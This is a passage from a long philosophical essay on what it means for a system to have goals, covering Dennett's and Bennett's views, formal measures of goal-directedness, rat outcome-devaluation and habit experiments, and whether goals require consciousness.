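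Dennett faces a similar question about the predictor, since the chess player must have beliefs about the computer. jbkjr replies that people also apply the intentional stance to themselves, with one part of the mind modelling another. That may explain how we come to think of ourselves as agents, but the same question then arises about the part that does the modelling. Dennett's appeal to objective patterns is a better answer, because it means that a player whose behaviour has the right pattern has beliefs even if nobody is watching.

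### Bennett's restriction

In Dennett's early account, adopting the intentional stance is a matter of convenience. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett argues that the stance needs a better justification, since chemistry could in principle explain the same movements more precisely. He answers that attributing goals can reveal a unity in behaviour that a mechanical explanation would miss. He therefore restricts the stance to cases where a single account in terms of goals covers a class of behaviour and no single mechanical account does, which excludes the thermostat.

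Bennett's main example is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We naturally say that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. If we discovered that one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett thinks we would say "so that's all it was" and withdraw the attribution. By contrast, an animal may get food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. It is hard to believe that one mechanism covers all these episodes and nothing else. Their common feature is that the animal had evidence that some movement would bring it food, and made that movement. Knowing this, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't predict which movements it will make.

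For Bennett, a mechanism is single if it links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings. The kinds must be those that matter to the animal. For example, an animal may seem to recognise fear in others from many different signs when it is detecting a single smell. The restriction is also a matter of degree, so an animal with a handful of mechanisms is a borderline case.

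Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that his condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. This makes the condition more objective than one based on convenience. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett answered that such a creature passes the test if it makes the same movement in response to many different clues, but that if it responds to only one kind of clue, there is little reason to say that it is trying.

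This second answer is less convincing when applied to people. Suppose a paralysed patient can only press a buzzer, and has learned that pressing it when a light comes on brings a drink. One kind of input leads to one kind of movement, but the patient still presses the buzzer in order to get a drink. Bennett could reply that the patient would try something else if they were able, and include that behaviour in the class. But the reason for including it seems to be that the patient wants a drink, which is Woodfield's explanation.

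The restriction can also help to identify which goal an animal has. Suppose that when a monkey gives a leopard alarm, the other monkeys climb trees. The caller's goal might be to make them climb, or to make them believe that a leopard is nearby. If it also calls when all the others are visibly in the trees already, getting them to climb cannot be the goal that all its calls share.

### The triviality objection

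We can also describe a system as having a goal by using a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, among others, has objected that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches. If the history in which the creature twitches exactly as it does has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, the creature achieves the highest possible utility. So does a marble if we treat its path in the same way. If maximising a utility function were enough for having a goal, everything would have one.

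The usual reply is that the description must help with prediction. We have to know when the creature twitches before we can write down its utility function, so we can't use the function to predict the next twitch. But we can assume before a game that a chess computer wants to win, and use that assumption to predict its moves in positions nobody has seen.

A related reply appeals to simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a system's behaviour. For the twitching creature, a program that prints "twitch" at the right times will be shorter than one that also describes the world and calculates which twitch has the highest utility. For a strong chess player, a program containing the rules and a search for winning moves will be much shorter than a list of every move in thousands of games. The lengths depend partly on the programming language, but changing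 the language alters them by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for thousands of games, but it could easily determine which program is shorter for a cat that crouches once in front of a mousehole.

Another problem with the appeal to prediction is that people differ in what they can predict. In his comments on jbkjr's essay, Shah says he expects programmers to be less likely than other people to treat a laptop as if it had a mind, because they understand how it works. If a goal is whatever helps someone predict a system, the laptop may have goals for its owner but none for the programmer who repairs it. Dennett can accept that the stance is more useful to some people than to others, but this doesn't answer Woodfield's question of whether the laptop has a goal.

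Shah also argues that past success with the intentional stance does not justify using it in new circumstances. jbkjr replies that we can require the attribution to keep working there, but agrees that we need assumptions about the system's inner workings to expect that it will. For example, if the opponent of the machine with the stored list switches to a four-by-four board, the machine will have no replies, whereas a machine that works out its moves from the rules might adapt. Dennett can say that the two machines therefore differ in behaviour. But their inner workings explain the difference, which is some reason to think that a goal is part of what produces the pattern of behaviour and not just the pattern itself.

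### Optimal for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, define the attribution of goals and beliefs mathematically. They describe a system by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs and actions. An observer attributes to the system a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and determines, at each step, whether success has occurred. It represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to achieve. The attribution is permissible if the policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

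The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because a rational system can have false beliefs. Taking an antibiotic is optimal for Peter in an environment where antibiotics cure flu and success means being cured. It is also optimal in one where antibiotics do nothing and success means swallowing a tablet. An observer can't choose between the two from Peter's policy alone.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution. One way to see this is to imagine an environment where success is equally likely whatever the system does, which makes every policy optimal. We might try to exclude such cases by requiring the policy to be *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment. But the policies that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always produce the same action after the same sequence:

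- For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it destroys all hope of success. The policy is uniquely optimal there.
- A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, so are the policies it is made from, and it is not uniquely optimal.

The test gives roughly the opposite of the results we wanted. A marble passes if we treat its position as its input and its movement as its output, while a mouse that goes to the cheese nine times out of ten, with chance deciding each time, fails. McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" because it challenges the hope of recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

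Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem. They show that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible later, although this can fail for systems with limited memory. The updating follows the ordinary rules of probability, except that the system must also reason as if it had not yet succeeded. This assumption is sensible. For example, someone who signals with a lamp to a ship that cannot reply should assume that nobody has seen the signal yet, because the next flash matters only if nobody has.

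They admit that their framework does not yet give a way to tell which permissible attributions are better. For example, the mathematics allows us to explain what an agent does by saying it believes that it would fail if it did anything else, though such an explanation is rarely helpful for real agents.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare attributions by how well they predict. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is higher the better a system's decisions fit the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given utility function. In slightly simplified notation:

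MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy and U is the utility function. In each decision, the system observes s and chooses d from n options. M(U) is a set of model policies, one for each level of average utility that the system could achieve, and each policy is as random as possible while achieving its level. Including every level allows for incompetent agents, and the randomness avoids assuming anything else about them. log m(d | s) measures how well a model m predicts the decision, and log(1/n) measures how well a random guess would do. Σ adds up the differences over the decisions, E averages over what the system actually does, and max selects the model that predicts best.

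In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each model says that the mouse goes to the cheese with some probability, and the best model uses the probability p with which it really does so. With logarithms to base 2, the score in bits per choice is:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

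| Choices of the cheese side | Score per choice |
|---|---|
| 10 in 10 | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | about 0.53 bits |
| 8 in 10 | about 0.28 bits |
| 5 in 10 | 0 bits |

For nine choices in ten, the sum is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53. The score measures the evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese rather than choosing at random. Ten correct choices give ten bits, so they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more probable if the mouse always goes to the cheese than if it chooses at random. Nine correct choices and one mistake are about 40 times more probable on the best model than on random choice. But ten trials are so few that a mouse choosing at random would score at least 0.12 bits per choice in about a third of such experiments, because it would pick one option seven or more times.

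The cheese has to change sides for this to be evidence of seeking food. Suppose the cheese is always on the left and the mouse goes left ten times. The hypothesis that it seeks food predicts every choice, but so does the hypothesis that it prefers the left-hand end. If the cheese is on each side five times, the two hypotheses come apart:

| What the mouse does | Score for "seeks food" | Score for "goes left" |
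|---|---|---|
| Follows the cheese | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The mouse that always goes left is like the gun bolted to face left, which hits its target only when the target happens to go that way. If the cheese always stayed on the left, the mouse would get a perfect score for seeking food even if it could not turn right.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality objection by restricting what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the mouse's own movements, any deterministic behaviour can get the maximum score, so they use outcomes such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Either way, the score depends on which outcomes the observer thought of measuring, so a low score may only mean that the mouse was after something else.

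### What the score leaves open

A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten also scores 0.53 bits, because its behaviour is equally far from random. A minus sign would fix this, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, but other difficulties are harder to fix.

A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Since nothing the mouse does can get it cheese, a determined search scores no higher than aimless wandering. The salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream would also score zero for the goal of reaching it, but this is one of the cases Woodfield's model handles best.

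Easy goals also tend to score low. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid towards a goal square, then enlarged the goal to two, three and four squares. The agent always followed an optimal policy, but its score for that goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, since success at an easy task could be an accident. But someone who reaches for the nearest of 20 glasses of water has the goal of drinking just as much as someone who crosses a desert for one.

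We also can't always use the score to determine which of several connected outcomes the system is pursuing. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further tests could distinguish some of these goals, for example by moving the smell without the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system affects an outcome only through some earlier condition, its score for the earlier condition, under the best-fitting utility function, is at least as high. If the final positions of the mouse and the cheese determine whether the mouse eats, its score for eating can't exceed its score for bringing about those positions. Woodfield can say that the mouse wants to eat and doesn't care about positions as such.

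Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score measures the fit between a system and an observer's model of it, not an objective property of the system. This seems too strong. Once the observer has chosen the outcomes and the utility function, whether the mouse scores 1 bit or 0 depends on the mouse. But the fit does not show what produces the behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the mark of agency even though it may mislead about what happens inside. Dennett would not see this as a problem, but Woodfield would. Two mice could both score 1 bit although one wants cheese and the other follows anything yellow.

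Looking inside a system doesn't easily solve the problem either, since systems with different mechanisms could pursue the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then tried to train linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But a network that sorts points into two groups hardly seems to have a goal, and the classifiers' failure doesn't show that the weights contained no information about the task.

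They also cite research on mice whose brains encoded progress through a task at each step, which they take to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This counts against a theory that requires the mouse to have a mental picture of the cheese. It is less of a problem for Woodfield, because a state that registers how much of the way to the cheese remains is arguably already about the cheese.

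## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit

One way to find out whether a mouse wants cheese is to make it dislike cheese and see whether it still goes after it. Experiments of this kind change the causes of behaviour instead of measuring its pattern, so they test Woodfield's model more directly. They also address a problem that Bennett (1991) describes in *How to read minds in behavior*, which is that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A rat that presses a lever may want food and think that the lever supplies it, or want to hear a click and think that the lever makes one. An experimenter who can change the desire without changing the belief, or the belief without changing the desire, may be able to tell these explanations apart.

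The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action, which Okasha takes from a paper of 2001:

- The *goal criterion* requires the action to depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. A rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants fails this test.
- The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to depend on the causal link between action and outcome. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this.

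The goal criterion tests for a desire and the instrumental criterion for a belief. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) say that goal-directed behaviour rests on a desire for an outcome and a belief about the causal relation between the action and that outcome. Their account comes from laboratory research, but it is very close to Woodfield's simple analysis, which came from analysing the words "in order to".

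### Putting rats off their food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used hungry rats and two kinds of food, sugar pellets and grain pellets. Their procedure, now called outcome devaluation, had three stages:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, and received the other kind free, whatever they did. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, they earned 50 pellets at one per press and another 50 at about one for every nine presses.
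2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. The experimenters put the lever back and counted presses, but gave no pellets.

The rats that had learned to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group. Adams and Dickinson found this both when the two foods came on separate days and when they alternated within each session. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike a food. Later tests, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed only in whether the disliked food was the one the lever had produced, so the rats must have learned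 which food that was.

The test had to be run without pellets because a pellet that now disgusted the rat would punish the press that produced it. Even a rat that pressed purely out of habit, and had never expected a pellet, would soon press less. Without pellets, the rat never experiences a press followed by food it dislikes, so to press less than the control group it must combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces sugar and that sugar is now disgusting. The comparison with the control group is essential because any rat will press less once the rewards stop.

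Nelson reports that in an experiment Adams published in 1980, after five days of training, an aversion to the pellets made no difference to how much rats pressed in a test without pellets, but the rats did press less once the pellets returned. Anyone who ran only the second test would have been misled into concluding that the rats were pressing to get food.

### How an action becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams investigated whether long training turns an action into a habit. He let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, always at one per press. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets using lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and compared them with the other half. Nelson summarises the results:

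| Pellets earned in training | Effect of the aversion without pellets | Effect once pellets returned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less pressing | Less pressing |
| 500 | No clear effect | Less pressing |

The rats that had earned 500 pellets had learned to dislike them, as the last column shows, but this did not affect their pressing until the pellets reappeared. On Woodfield's model they were not pressing in order to get food, because they didn't want it.

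The same may be true of the rats that earned 500 pellets and still liked them. They wanted the food and may well have known how to get it, but the desire does not seem to have made them press. Some evidence suggests that rats keep this knowledge after long training. Nelson describes a 2003 experiment in which Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated part of the frontal cortex in heavily trained rats, whose pressing then became sensitive to the value of the food again. Woodfield needed the word "because", since a rat can have the right desire and the right knowledge while something else produces its behaviour.

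The number of presses does not seem to explain the change. Adams trained other rats to make about as many presses as the 500-pellet group for only 100 pellets. An aversion still reduced pressing in rats that did this in two days, but not in rats that took ten. He also gave some rats nine sessions of free pellets with no lever available, and then had them make 500 presses. The aversion did not reduce their pressing either, although it did in rats that had made a similar number of presses without the free pellets. Experience of the food therefore seems to contribute to the habit, even when the rat does nothing to earn the food.

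How presses earn food also matters. On a *ratio* schedule, each press has a certain chance of producing a pellet. On an *interval* schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues found that an aversion reduced pressing in rats trained on ratio schedules but not in those trained on interval schedules, whether they matched the schedules for the chance of a pellet per press or for the number of pellets per minute.

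Perez and Dickinson explain this by how much the rat gains from pressing faster. If it presses B times a minute and gets Y pellets a minute, then roughly:

- on a ratio schedule, Y = nB, where n is the chance of a pellet per press;
- on an interval schedule, Y = B / (tB + a), where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions.

If n is one tenth, going from 10 presses a minute to 20 on a ratio schedule doubles the rat's pellets from one a minute to two. On an interval schedule with t and a both equal to 1, the same increase in pressing raises the rate only from 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95. Perez and Dickinson propose that the rat remembers how many presses it made and how many pellets it got in each of several recent stretches of time, and that its pressing is goal-directed to the extent that the two numbers rise and fall together.

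This may also explain the effect of long training. A rat that presses at a steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it stops. In his own experiments, Nelson found that habits developed as the rate of pressing became stable, and that rats became sensitive to the food's value again if he disrupted their routine by changing the schedule or the size of the reward. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats on interval schedules remained sensitive to the food's value if they had trained with two levers that produced different foods. While pressing one lever, such a rat learns what happens when it doesn't press the other.

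However, long training does not always produce a habit. In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla trained the same rats moderately on one action and extensively on another, and found that devaluing the food reduced both equally. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats were still sensitive to the value of alcohol after at least 100 training sessions. Colwill and Rescorla's rats had learned several actions and worked for two rewards, which fits the idea that choice keeps behaviour goal-directed. But Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, also gave mice two levers and two rewards, and found that extensive practice did make an action insensitive to the reward's value. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found the same insensitivity in rats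 that had only just begun training. The amount of training is therefore not enough to tell whether an action is goal-directed or a habit.

### Changing what the action does

An experimenter can test the belief rather than the desire by leaving the food as attractive as before and changing how the animal gets it. Dickinson and three colleagues did this with rats in 1998. As Nelson describes it, the rats worked two levers for pellets until they had earned either 120 or 360 from each. The experimenters then began to deliver a sugar solution as well, about every 30 seconds, but any press on one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets, so this delay was the only new difference between them.

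The rats with less training pressed the lever that delayed sugar less often than the other one. The rats with more training pressed both about equally, and so kept delaying their sugar. A rat that had become distracted or less hungry would have pressed both levers less, so the comparison is a fairly good test of whether rats can learn what a particular action does. But unlike the devaluation test, it allows them to learn from new rewards. A sceptic could say that the sugar strengthened whatever the rat was doing when it arrived, and that the rat was never pressing the delaying lever at that moment. The case for a belief is therefore stronger when rats pass both tests.

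In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry cockerel chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup that moved in the same direction as they did. For 20 of them, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could catch up with it. For the other 20, it moved twice as far, so they had to walk away from the cup to get the food. If the cup was a metre away and the chick walked 20 centimetres towards it, the cup retreated 40 centimetres and the gap grew to 1.2 metres. If the chick walked 20 centimetres away, the cup followed by 40 centimetres and the gap shrank to 80 centimetres.

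The chicks that could catch the cup did well, but the others kept chasing it. Heyes and Dickinson had argued in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on both, and the chicks' behaviour does not seem to depend on any belief about how to reach the food. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching the food works.

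Heyes and Dickinson's (1995) reply, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describes what happens when a pigeon's pecking cancels its food. The pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After a while the signal no longer meant food, and the pigeon lost interest in it. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, the food returned, the signal became attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should not have made it start again.

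This is good evidence about pigeons that peck at signals, and Hershberger's chicks may have been doing something similar. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching so that they could never approach or touch food. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food and made feeding movements at it. They can't have learned from experience that approaching food is a way to get it. Hershberger's chicks may therefore have been unable to do anything but approach the cup when they saw it.

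The chicks could still have had the goal of reaching the food, even though they didn't learn how to get it. Someone reversing a car with a trailer for the first time usually turns the wheel the wrong way, and may keep doing so for several minutes, but still wants to get the trailer into the parking space. Woodfield allows beliefs to be false, as Peter's belief about antibiotics was. The chicks' failure to learn suggests that they had no real belief about how to get the food, which would exclude them from his core concept. But if some state in them was about the food and drove the chase, they could still have a goal in his broader sense. To find out, an experimenter would need to put the chicks off the food and see whether they still ran after it.

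### Habits in people

People also adjust their actions when an outcome loses its value, and their beliefs about an action depend on how it is rewarded. Perez and Dickinson describe a 2001 study in which Reed had people press the space bar in an imaginary investment task. Participants thought pressing was more effective on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, even when Reed matched how often pressing was rewarded. Because rats cannot report their beliefs, these reports are useful support for the idea that ratio schedules produce stronger beliefs about what an action does.

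Choice seems to matter for children too. In 2011 Klossek, Yu and Dickinson taught three- and four-year-olds two actions that played different video clips. Some children could always choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time, but both groups performed each action equally often. The researchers then showed one clip until the children tired of it. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the action that played the other clip. The rest used both actions equally, as if it made no difference which clip they got.

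Longer training alone has not reliably created habits in people. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* cites a study by Tricomi and colleagues as evidence that it can, but in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of research on people and animals, also notes that actions often remain sensitive to the value of their outcome after extensive training.

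These failures don't show that people have no habits. Nelson quotes a man in a diary study who meant to get his car out, but stopped in the porch on the way and put on his boots and gardening jacket. A few days in a laboratory may be too short to produce that sort of routine. Unlike rats, people can also work out from the instructions what an experiment is about.

Even experiments that seem to find human habits may be misleading. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if the devaluation is too weak, researchers will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still want another, and so keep pressing a button to get one. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by continuing until their rats refused the food. People may also stop wanting the crisps but keep pressing because they think the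 experimenter expects it. They would then have a goal, although not the one the experiment was designed to test.

### Plovers, jays and spiders

Laboratory tests are artificial, and some of the most striking behaviour that looks goal-directed occurs in the wild. When a predator approaches its young, a piping plover moves away from them, dragging its wing as though injured. The psychologist Carolyn Ristau found that the display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves. She argued in 1991 that *wanting* to lead the intruder away best explains the bird's precision and timing.

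Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. They wait to hide it if other birds are watching, and choose places that the others can't see. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argued in 2006 that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this behavior. The argument is notable coming from Dickinson, who has generally been strict about when to attribute such states to animals.

The *Portia* spider shows why observations like these need to be backed by experiments. Its detours look planned but follow a simple rule about horizontal lines. In a normal environment, the rule produces the most direct route to the prey, so someone who only watched the spider hunt would have little reason to doubt that it had a plan.

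The plover could be following a similar rule, such as moving away from the nest while the predator follows and flapping harder when it stops. Its sensitivity to the predator's movements does not exclude this, because a rule can be sensitive to movement too. Ristau's explanation would be more convincing if the bird also passed something like Dickinson's tests. An experimenter could use a model predator that headed for the nest whenever the plover displayed and withdrew whenever it kept still. A plover that wanted to protect its chicks and understood what its display was doing should learn to keep still. Most plovers would probably fail, as Hershberger's chicks did, but failure would count only against the belief about what the display does. Similarly, a jay that waits until it is alone might only have a disposition not to hide food when it can see another bird. But jays protect their food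 in several different ways, and a separate rule for each begins to look contrived. Bennett thought that this kind of unity, in which different behaviours serve the same end, would justify talking about goals.

### Whether a goal requires causal knowledge

Okasha agrees with Allen and Bekoff, and with the philosopher Peter Carruthers, that the instrumental criterion is too demanding. An animal that can learn how its rewards depend on its actions could reason that if it did one thing it would get another, but in his view behaviour can come from states like beliefs and desires without such reasoning. He would accept an animal's behaviour as goal-directed if it is flexible and complex enough to rule out any other kind of explanation. He admits that this is vaguer than Dickinson's criteria and that applying it always takes some judgement.

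Heyes and Dickinson think that beliefs and desires are too easy to attribute without strict tests. People are inclined to see them even in sunflowers that turn to the sun, and natural selection has made much animal behaviour look sensible whether or not the animal has any reason for it. They conclude that we can tell the difference only by putting animals in situations where their usual behaviour stops working. The spider *Portia* supports this conclusion, since following its rule looks like planning as long as its surroundings are normal. Okasha's standard also depends on which explanations people have thought of. *Portia* might well have met that standard before anyone discovered the rule about horizontal lines.

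Heyes and Dickinson also ask how we could recognise a belief that never guides behaviour rationally. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that a bee's mental map might be about the bee's surroundings even if the bee fails Dickinson's tests. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the map may be about something only from the observer's point of view. This is a reasonable point about evidence, but an animal could have a belief that nobody can detect.

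Heyes and Dickinson also do not treat failure in a single experiment as conclusive. Rats that have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry do not change their behaviour when they become thirsty instead, unless they have already had the solution, along with food pellets, while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might expect thirst to make the rats want the solution more and work harder for it, and so wrongly conclude that their behaviour had nothing to do with desire. Dickinson's criteria are therefore best treated as a way of collecting strong evidence for desires and beliefs, not as a definition of having a goal. If they were a definition, an animal that could learn nothing new about the effects of its actions could not have goals, however much it wanted things.

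Butterfill argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because neither of the models he considers fits every case. He questions the idea that every action must either have a rational explanation or be a mere response. Woodfield's distinction between a core and a broader concept is compatible with this view.

### McFarland's doubts

In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, a debate edited by Montefiore and Noble (1989), the ethologist McFarland questioned whether scientists who study animal behaviour need the concept of goal-directed behaviour. He regarded even human goals as a delusion. As Okasha understands him, he questioned the concept because he didn't believe in mental representations, since he could not see how to reconcile beliefs and desires with what neuroscientists know about the brain.

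Alan Montefiore replied that we need these concepts to make sense of meaningful language. That may be true, but it doesn't help with rats, which don't use language. Denis Noble, a physiologist, argued that intentionality is responsible for our actions but denied that intentions cause events in the brain. His position is awkward for Woodfield as well as for McFarland, because on Woodfield's model a goal exists only where a desire and a belief produce the behaviour.

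The devaluation experiments are hard to explain without attributing representations to rats. Something in the rat has to record that the lever produces sugar, or a later aversion to sugar could not affect its pressing. A follower of McFarland might reply that the lever merely reminds the rat of sugar, which reminds it of being ill, so it avoids the lever without having a goal. However, this fits badly with the comparison of ratio and interval schedules. When the experimenters matched the number of pellets per minute, the lever should have reminded both groups of food about equally, but the aversion affected only the rats trained on the ratio schedule. The difference seems to come from how the food depended on what the rats did.

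Research on the brain has also made McFarland's worry less serious. Nelson describes experiments by Yin and colleagues on two neighbouring parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to the part nearer the middle became insensitive both to the value of the food and to whether pressing produced it. Rats with damage to the part nearer the side remained sensitive to the food's value when pressing, despite training that would normally have created a habit. These results suggest that Dickinson's distinction corresponds to a real difference in how the brain produces behaviour, though they don't prove that the rats have beliefs and desires.

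### What the rats want and believe

Moderately trained rats therefore satisfy Woodfield's simple analysis about as well as any non-human animal could be expected to. They stop working for food they dislike, and they learn when an action no longer helps. Perez and Dickinson also cite a devaluation effect in monkeys, which is evidence of desire and of some knowledge of which action leads to which outcome. The case for jays and plovers depends more on how plausible the alternative explanations are. Hershberger's chicks do not satisfy the analysis when they chase the cup, and neither does a pigeon that pecks at a signal for food. These verdicts apply to particular pieces of behaviour, not to species. The same rat can press a lever to get food in its first week and out of habit a month later, and it would be strange to say that it had stopped being an agent.

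Woodfield's full analysis is more demanding than these tests. It requires the rat to want to press the lever as well as to want food, and to believe that the time is right. A rat that presses when the lever reappears may have that belief, or the sight of the lever may trigger the press without it.

The experiments also don't establish exactly what the rat wants. Devaluing the pellets can show that the rat was not pressing for the click, because a rat that wanted the click would keep pressing. But perhaps the rat wanted nourishment all along, and its illness changed its *belief* about whether sugar is nourishing. It would press less whether the illness changed that belief or its desire for sugar. This is Bennett's problem again, because an experiment intended to change only a desire may change a belief instead.

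A different experiment suggests that the rat's desire is fairly specific. Dickinson and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) that rats trained to press for pellets while hungry pressed just as much when they were less hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. If they had wanted only to relieve their hunger, they should have pressed less once they were less hungry. They seem instead to have valued these particular pellets, and to have needed to taste them again when less hungry before they valued them less.

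The content of the belief is just as uncertain. Woodfield's Peter believes that taking a tablet *contributes to* curing his flu. The rat in Perez and Dickinson's theory only tracks how many presses it has made and how many pellets it has received. It could pass both of Dickinson's tests without any idea that one thing causes another, as long as the two numbers are normally correlated because pressing produces food. Whether this counts as a belief about causes depends on how much else a creature must be able to do with it. A person who believes that a lever produces sugar can tell someone else, or wonder whether the machine is empty.

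Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that we should not demand this much. In her view, an animal that lacks general concepts can still have reasons for acting that work only in a particular context, provided that it can make mistakes and its reasons are connected with one another. The rat seems to qualify, at least inside the experimental box, because it can combine what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the sugar, and it can be wrong about both. If Hurley is right, the rat can press the lever to get sugar without a general concept of cause, and these experiments don't require us to suppose that it feels anything when it does.

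## Whether pursuing a goal requires consciousness

The rats' behaviour may not require us to suppose that they feel anything, but Dickinson thinks that they do, and that their feelings give the sugar its value as a goal. If he is right, goals and consciousness are more closely connected than Woodfield's analysis suggests, since it mentions desires and beliefs without saying whether they must be conscious. The dispute involves three claims:

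- Something in the agent must be about the goal.
- There must be something it is like to be in the state that is about the goal.
- The agent must be aware of having the goal.

Someone who thinks that an agent must represent its goal can reject the other two claims. A desire can also be conscious without the agent being aware of having it, and vice versa. O'Brien's hungry cat may feel its desire for the pigeon without noticing that it has one, while a man may accept his therapist's word that he has spent years trying to impress his father, although he has never felt any such wish. He is now aware of the goal, but the desire may still not be conscious. Evidence that people pursue goals without being aware of them is therefore easy to mistake for evidence that pursuing a goal doesn't require consciousness.

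### Desires defined by what they do

In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) uses the term *functional intentionality* for theories that define beliefs and desires by their causal roles, as Michael Smith's definition does. On one version, a dog believes that its bowl contains food if one of its states carries that information and guides the dog's behaviour as beliefs do. Anderson opposes this view but describes it as dominant among philosophers and cognitive scientists. He quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who held that intentional states are "functional states specified by their job descriptions" but doubted that conscious experience could be explained in the same way.

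The argument for goals without consciousness runs as follows:

1. A desire or belief is whatever state plays the right causal role.
2. A state can play that role without being conscious.
3. Behaviour has a goal if a desire and a belief produce it in the right way.
4. So behaviour can have a goal even if no conscious state produces it.

Woodfield's model supplies the premise that desires and beliefs produce goal-directed behaviour, and everyday life offers some support for the premise that they can do so while unconscious. Peter does not stop wanting to be cured of his flu when he falls asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, without bringing that desire to mind. Davidson required only that the cook would have reasoned from the desire and the matching belief if he had been aware of them.

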